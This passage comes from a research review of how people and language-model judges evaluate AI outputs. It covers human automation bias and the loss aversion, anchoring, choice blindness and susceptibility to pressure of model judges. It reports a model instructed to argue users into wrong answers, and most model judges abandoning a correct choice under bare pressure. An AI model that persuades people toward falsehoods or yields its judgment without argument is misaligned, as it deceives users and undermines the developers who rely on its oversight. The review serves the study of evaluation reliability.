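On average, participants did not defer much more than they should have. Across all questions they moved towards the model's guess by 1.33, while an accuracy of 75% would justify 1.10 and an informative conversation could justify a little more. Their main difficulty was telling right guesses from wrong ones. Accepting every guess would have given them about 30 more right answers out of 768. Trying to correct their automation bias by making them defer less on every question would probably have made them less accurate.

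Participants who read both arguments shifted less towards the model's guess (1.07) than the others did (1.60). They were also right more often when the guess was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the improvement from the conversation did not differ significantly between the groups. Offering a £6 bonus made no difference either, but the bonus depended on whether imitating a participant's questions could help another AI, which gave participants only a weak incentive to get their own answers right.

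The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer despite a wrong guess. In 40, participants had got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. In another 20, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Looking for contradictions would not expose a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives people well.

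### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the second study had more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

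The lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. In the first of two waves of participants, the lists made people significantly less accurate. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the second wave, where participants earned $15 for each correct answer.

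Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose a search turns up a supporting fact 60% of the time if an answer is right and 40% of the time if it is wrong. Finding a supporting fact should raise the log-odds that the answer is right by 0.41, and not finding one should lower them by 0.41. When the answer is wrong, an evaluator who counts both outcomes lowers the log-odds by an average of 0.08 per search, while one who ignores failed searches raises them by 0.16. So research should lower confidence in wrong answers on average if people weigh it correctly. But only about 12 of the 48 answers were wrong, and a few questions with unusually misleading sources could have produced the same rise.

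Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show whether seeing the AI's answers made good researchers less accurate.

A 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging, because people who talked to a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). A replication showed a larger gap. This suggests that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. But hard questions may just have led to longer conversations, and on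 a reading-comprehension task the number of messages made no difference.

If that was their strategy, its advantage will shrink as models improve. Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 20% of the questions and defers on the rest to a model that is right on 60% of them. She scores 68%, while the model alone scores 60% if it is also right on 60% of the questions she knows. Once the model gets all of those questions right, her score is no higher than the model's.

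### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

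The combination of person and AI beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better at the task, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One experiment illustrates the difference with two tasks that used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy. The fake-review results are almost the same as those in the first study by Recchia and colleagues.

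| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation had no significant effect on whether the person and AI together did better than either alone. Differences between studies account for 97.7% of the variation in results, so the average effect of −0.23 is a poor predictor of the result on any particular task.

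Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from the 171 effect sizes in experiments that also tested the AI alone. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this was a correlation across studies.

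### Suggestions that evaluators see first

Many companies ask people to review labels that an AI has already proposed. These proposals can act as anchors, like the irrelevant numbers in classic anchoring experiments, except that they usually contain real information. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people mark which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided which labels it received. Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When annotators saw its suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, whether or not they were marked "AI".

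A majority vote can magnify a smaller shift in individual decisions. If every label had the same chance of acceptance and annotators decided independently, a rise in each person's chance of accepting a label from 45% to 70% would be enough to produce the larger shift in the majority vote. In the noisy-choice model, that rise corresponds to a default pull η of about 1.1. The shift is not necessarily a bias, because the themes are open to interpretation and some suggestions may have pointed out something that people had missed. But it does distort evaluation, because GPT-4's score for agreement with the human labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when those labels came from people who had seen its suggestions.

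In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers presented the figures as an AI's output, but had chosen them themselves and planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the rules about what to count. Participants rejected fewer figures when they were asked to supply the right figure for each one they rejected. Those with more favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no difference, and neither did making the first three figures all right or all wrong.

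How accurately people check answers also depends on what they are shown. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, so the researchers gave people only those and kept the AI's verdicts on the rest, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict, accuracy reached 91.3%. Showing people the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning made them rely on it too much.

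### Advice that is usually wrong

Some researchers try to isolate bias by giving people bad advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people questions about obscure visual details in films, which the study's AI almost always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. In another, it cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Paying for correct answers and charging for wrong ones made people consult the AI a little less often, but they still rarely declined to answer.

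Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results, because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know that, and someone who has found AI useful on other questions might reasonably expect it to know about films. Several leading models did get most of the questions right. The experiments show how harmful deference can be, but they don't provide a value for b.

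In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 123 students discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation, so they could judge how reliable the AI was. On the fifth question, the model always argued against the student's own answer. It persuaded 95% of students when it had been right on all four earlier questions, 80% when it had been right on two, and 61% when it had been wrong on all four.

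Even the 61% is hard to classify. After four errors in a row, a student who began with no idea of the model's accuracy should estimate it at about 1 in 6. A student whose earlier experience was equivalent to seeing it get 15 of 20 answers right should still estimate it at 15 in 24, or 63%. Students felt unsure about the fifth question, so deferring to the model could make sense for the second student but not for the first.

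Across the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students followed helpful models more often than unhelpful ones only when they received feedback. With feedback, they followed helpful models 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%. Evaluators often work without feedback, because companies need them most where nobody has the answers yet.

### Older research on automation

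Researchers studied automation bias in aviation and medicine long before chatbots existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises their distinction between errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An evaluator who approves a wrong answer makes an error of commission. Someone who supervises an AI agent and waits for it to report trouble may also make errors of omission.

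The older findings correctly predict the direction of the error and some of the conditions that worsen it. For example, a review of clinical decision support identified the effort of checking as one influence on whether people follow bad advice, and Beck and colleagues found fewer corrections when correcting took more work. But none of the experiments above tested whether a rate measured in a cockpit or a hospital predicts the rate for people who check AI answers. The new results also differ too much from one another for any single rate to fit them.

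| Situation | Wrong AI answers that people accepted |
|---|---|
| Emissions figure with wrong digits | 18% |
| Emissions figure that broke the counting rules | 69% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, after a conversation | about 62% |
| Reasoning question, model right on two of four earlier ones | 71% |
| Reasoning question, model right on all four earlier ones | 96% |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that language models, unlike earlier automated aids, give fluent explanations with their advice, which makes it more credible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that systems that act on their own over many steps require new forms of oversight.

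### Why the parameter moves as models improve

When a model's accuracy rises from 75% to 90%, the correct allowance for its answer rises from 1.10 to 2.20. An evaluator who adds 1.33 in both cases, the average shift in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, defers slightly too much to the first model and far too little to the second. The sign of b therefore changes even though her behavior stays the same.

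Evaluators change over time, however. In the study by Jain and colleagues, they improved with practice to the point where the AI's evidence no longer helped them and its verdicts made their judgments worse. Evaluators may also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention, and that long reliance on AI erodes the skills they need to catch its errors. Their trust in AI may also grow. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports a survey in which the share of people who thought all of an AI's answers to simple problems were correct rose from 22% to 48% over three waves, though each wave had only 19 to 32 respondents.

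Better models may also argue more persuasively for wrong answers. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

It also becomes harder to measure how often evaluators accept wrong answers as the model makes fewer errors. A developer needs about 100 wrong answers to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. If the model errs 1% of the time, evaluators must check about 10,000 answers to see that many. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and evaluators who see many of them may become more suspicious than usual.

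### How far the four levels hold for evaluators

The direction of the bias partly transfers. People who see an AI's answer move towards it, and without feedback they often keep doing so when it is wrong. But they don't always defer too much. Participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues would have scored higher by deferring every time. A developer should therefore compare evaluators' scores with the score from accepting every answer before trying to reduce their trust in the AI.

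The formula with b is a reasonable starting point, but these experiments did not test it. To fit it, a developer would have to tell evaluators how accurate the model is and record their probabilities before and after they see its answer. She would also need at least two values of b, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, because a single value can't describe how well an evaluator tells them apart.

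A population average from aviation, medicine or another AI task can't safely be applied to people checking a more capable AI. An estimate for one AI model may not even apply to its successor.

Attitude to AI is the most promising predictor of an individual's deference, but a questionnaire score does not give a value of b. Recchia and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.25) between accuracy and skill with numbers. None of these studies measured the same person's deference on two tasks, so a developer who wants a value for one person has to estimate it from that person's own checks.

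## When the overseer is a language model

Language models now do much of the rating and checking that people used to do. A model judge follows a set of instructions to score an answer or pick the better of two. Most published tests suggest that human bias parameters don't describe these models, even though the models learned from human text.

### Loss aversion close to 1

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine chatbot models choose between sure amounts and 50/50 gambles, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. They ran each model 30 times on different sets of gambles and fitted prospect theory to the choices. In the table, the loss-aversion coefficients λ come from gambles that mixed gains with losses, while the accuracy figures come from fits to all the gambles.

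| Model | λ | Choices that prospect theory predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 86.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 94.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 93.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 76.0% |

The theory poorly predicted the choices of the models with the highest and lowest λ. Llama 4 Maverick took only 32% of the gambles that were better on average than the sure amount and 23% of those that were worse, so its λ of 1.59 may reflect a general reluctance to gamble.

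Eight of the nine models have a λ below 1.33, the value below which the rater in the savings example prefers the fund. If one of these eight marks the deposit account as better, something other than loss aversion probably explains the choice, and a developer who assumes a λ of 2.25 will correct for a bias the model hardly has.

Marks and Vollberg contrast these results with human averages of about 2. But the stakes they used never exceeded £12, and some experiments find little or no loss aversion in people at stakes that small. The models may therefore differ less from people than this comparison suggests.

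The same models treated losses differently when they rated outcomes instead of choosing between them. When asked to rate how a single gain or loss would feel on a scale from −50 to 50, most gave gains more extreme ratings than losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about 50 and equal losses at about −25. Marks and Vollberg also had two models rate all the outcomes in one prompt. The ratings became almost proportional to the money, and the gap between gains and losses vanished for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5. These differences violate procedure invariance, so a bias parameter estimated when a judge compares answers may not hold when the same judge scores them one at a time.

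### One model, several values

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, found much less stable values. They gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries, 256 times each, and told them not to calculate expected values. Qwen2.5-14B had a λ of 1.91, close to the human average of 1.955. However, the fitted theory's predictions of how often it chose an option were off by 26 percentage points on average, so the human-like λ did not describe its behaviour.

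The researchers then replaced the probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely", after measuring what probability each model attached to each phrase.

| λ for | Numbers only | Words for the safer lottery | Words for the riskier lottery | Words for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.95 | 2.01 | 1.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 2.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.01 | 2.26 | 0.27 |

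For Qwen2.5-32B, the 95% confidence interval is 1.13 to 1.30 with numbers and 1.95 to 2.09 with words for the riskier lottery. These intervals are narrow because of the 256 repetitions. They don't account for the effect of new questions or wordings, and only seven of the 35 pairs involved losses.

Some of the movement may have come from a change in the odds, because the phrases did not closely match the percentages they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, but the model treated them as about 46% and 98%, or 32% and 68% when rescaled to add up to 100%.

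Training also affects how models choose. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, nearly always picked the gamble with the higher average payoff. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so much less consistently. Neither group closely matched people's choices. The highest correlation among the leading models was 0.42.

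Conversational models were also more sensitive than people to the order of the options and to whether outcomes were framed as gains or losses, whereas reasoning models were nearly immune to both. A developer who applied a framing parameter estimated from people would probably correct too little for a conversational judge and too much for a reasoning one. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference. Asking for a one-sentence justification moved most conversational models closer to choosing the higher average payoff, while asking for mathematical reasoning often moved them back.

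### When the choices do not determine λ

Ge and colleagues found that the formula can create apparent differences. When every outcome is a loss, the formula uses λ and the rationality parameter β only as a product, so λ = 2 with β = 1 predicts the same choices as λ = 1 with β = 2. For several reasoning models, the standard formula gave λ and β values of 1,000, the highest allowed. For people, it gave an exponent of 0.04 in the value function, which implies extreme aversion to risk. A version with separate β values for gains and losses fitted about as well but gave an exponent of 0.87.

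λ is also hard to estimate when a model's choices are very consistent. In a second experiment by Marks and Vollberg, about buying shares, models often accepted every favourable gamble and refused every gamble in which the gain equalled the loss. Any λ slightly above 1 reproduces this pattern. The fitting procedure still returned 1.106, with a narrow confidence interval, and Marks and Vollberg rightly warn against interpreting this estimate.

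Instructions can also make λ impossible to estimate. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered a small Qwen3 model gambles with even chances of a gain or a loss. With reasoning on and no emotional instruction, the model showed little loss aversion. When a prompt told it to act afraid, it rejected every gamble, which is compatible with any sufficiently large λ.

The researchers also induced fear by changing the model's internal activations directly. The model then required an extra gain before it would risk any loss. Suppose this extra gain is $2 and λ is 1. The model needs a gain of $3 to risk $1, and a gain of $12 to risk $10. A developer who leaves the extra gain out of the fit will estimate λ as 3 from the small gamble and 1.2 from the large one. Few developers would tell a judge to be afraid, but an instruction to act as a cautious safety reviewer might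 have a similar effect.

### Earlier scores as anchors

Anchors usually shift models' estimates in the same direction as people's. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six small, older open models on questions such as what percentage of United Nations members are Asian countries. Each prompt mentioned an arbitrary 10 or 65. The higher number usually raised the estimate, and the median shift across models was 7.17 percentage points. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic experiment, the same anchors moved people's median estimate by 20 points. In the simple model of anchoring, the strength w is about 0.13 for the models and 0.36 for the people. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from a single question.

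For a model judge, an anchor is more likely to be an earlier score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5 (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026). In one condition, the prompt described the answer as a revision and gave a previous score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. This lowered the average score from seven of the eight models by more than the choice of answers could easily explain.

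Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest shift, 0.71 points, with an effect size d of −0.44. Llama 3.2 3B shifted by only 0.25 points but had a d of −0.71, because its scores varied less. The shift also varied by task, averaging 0.05 points across models for reviews of computer code and 0.34 for factual answers.

The weighted-average formula with w predicts that a previous score of 1 pulls a judgment down further than a score of 3.5. In a closer test of GPT-4.1, the presence of the revision note and previous score mattered much more than the score's exact value. Llama 3.2 3B partly showed the same pattern. A fixed penalty may therefore describe these judges better than w. The judges were not told that the scores were random, so giving them some weight could be reasonable, but it still made the new scores less independent. In another test, on one model and one task, neither step-by-step reasoning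 nor a warning to ignore the note reduced the total effect. Removing the earlier score from the prompt is simpler than trying to correct for it.

### Judges that lose track of their own choices

Wu adapted the choice-blindness test, which most human raters failed, for fifteen model judges. Each judge picked one of two answers and gave reasons. The next message calmly told the judge that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%.

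The judges had an advantage over people because their original choices and reasons remained in the conversation. Wu therefore repeated the test with only a label, such as "B", as the judge's first reply. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%, and three other judges also did significantly worse. The label alone was enough for a judge to spot the error. Wu concludes that some judges had matched the new message against the wording of their earlier reasons without checking which answer they had chosen. Six judges remained almost perfect without the reasons.

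Judges that resisted a false statement still gave in to pressure. In another condition, they received a message that correctly named their choice but called the other answer much better and asked them to reconsider, without giving an argument. The median judge of the thirteen gave in 91.4% of the time. No loss-aversion or anchoring parameter from psychology would have predicted this, so a developer has to test for it separately.

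### Why a familiar answer proves little

Language models learn to predict text that probably includes the disease problem, the usual answers and many explanations of them. A model can therefore reproduce people's preference for saving 200 lives for certain without having anything like prospect theory's value function. In that case, its answer gives little reason to expect the theory to predict its choices in an unfamiliar problem. Valencia-Clavijo left the classic question about African countries out of the averages for this reason, and Ge and colleagues avoided exact copies of well-known gambles.

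Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show how readily models copy reported behaviour. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would choose the 12 Tenits, so the report is not evidence that people favour Tenits. The models still favoured the currency people had chosen in such reports.

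The researchers also gave the models scientific papers with average λ values of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. Models given papers with higher values tended to make more loss-averse choices, even though the papers described loss aversion as a bias. This supports the training-text explanation without proving it. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, which encourages imitation, and text in a prompt may affect a model differently from text in training. Most models in Marks and Vollberg's experiment also had a λ near 1, rather than the value near 2 that would be expected if they simply repeated the literature. Training in calculation may override the copied pattern when a problem states its odds in numbers.

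### Measuring the judge itself

A developer has less need to use bias estimates from psychology when the overseer is a model, because they can measure the model's bias directly. They can show it the same answer with and without a cue in separate sessions, without memory or fatigue affecting the judgments. They can also routinely repeat the test several hundred times, which would be impractical with each human rater. Marks and Vollberg paid about $70 for access to the models in both of their experiments, and Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 usable judgments.

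Adding more answers would help estimate a model's bias more precisely than repeating judgments of the same ones. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 8,000 judgments from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in each condition, but the 95% interval for its average shift still ran from −1.14 to −0.25 points because the shift varied across the 20 answers it scored.

The estimate is also specific to one version of the model, one prompt and one set of settings. The provider withdrew one of the models in Marks and Vollberg's project before their main experiment, and the service they used may use the same model name for different versions over time. A developer should keep a calibration set and rerun it after every change to the model or the prompt.

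Loss aversion is easy to measure in a language model, but the measurement doesn't show whether it is an error. A judge with a λ of 1 follows expected value, but Marks and Vollberg point out that it may then recommend risks that a loss-averse user would find unacceptable.

### Transfer to model judges, level by level

The direction of anchoring usually transfers, although one of the eight judges showed almost no effect. Loss aversion is weak or absent in most of the models tested with numerical gambles, and sensitivity to framing depends heavily on how the developer trained the model.

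The mathematical forms can usefully summarise a model's choices, but a good fit is not evidence that models and people share a mechanism. Prospect theory fits many reasoning models well mainly because they come close to maximising the average payoff, which the theory includes as a special case. Its loss-aversion parameter, λ, can change with the wording, and w does not describe how at least one judge responds to earlier scores.

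Human population averages do not transfer to language model judges. An average across models would be little better, because a company may use a single judge for millions of ratings, with no other judges' errors to offset its own.

An individual value is much easier to obtain for a model than for a person, because a developer can measure it for the exact version, prompt and task in use. None of these studies tested whether a λ estimated from gambles predicts how the same model rates financial advice, so a developer using the model to rate advice should measure λ on that task.
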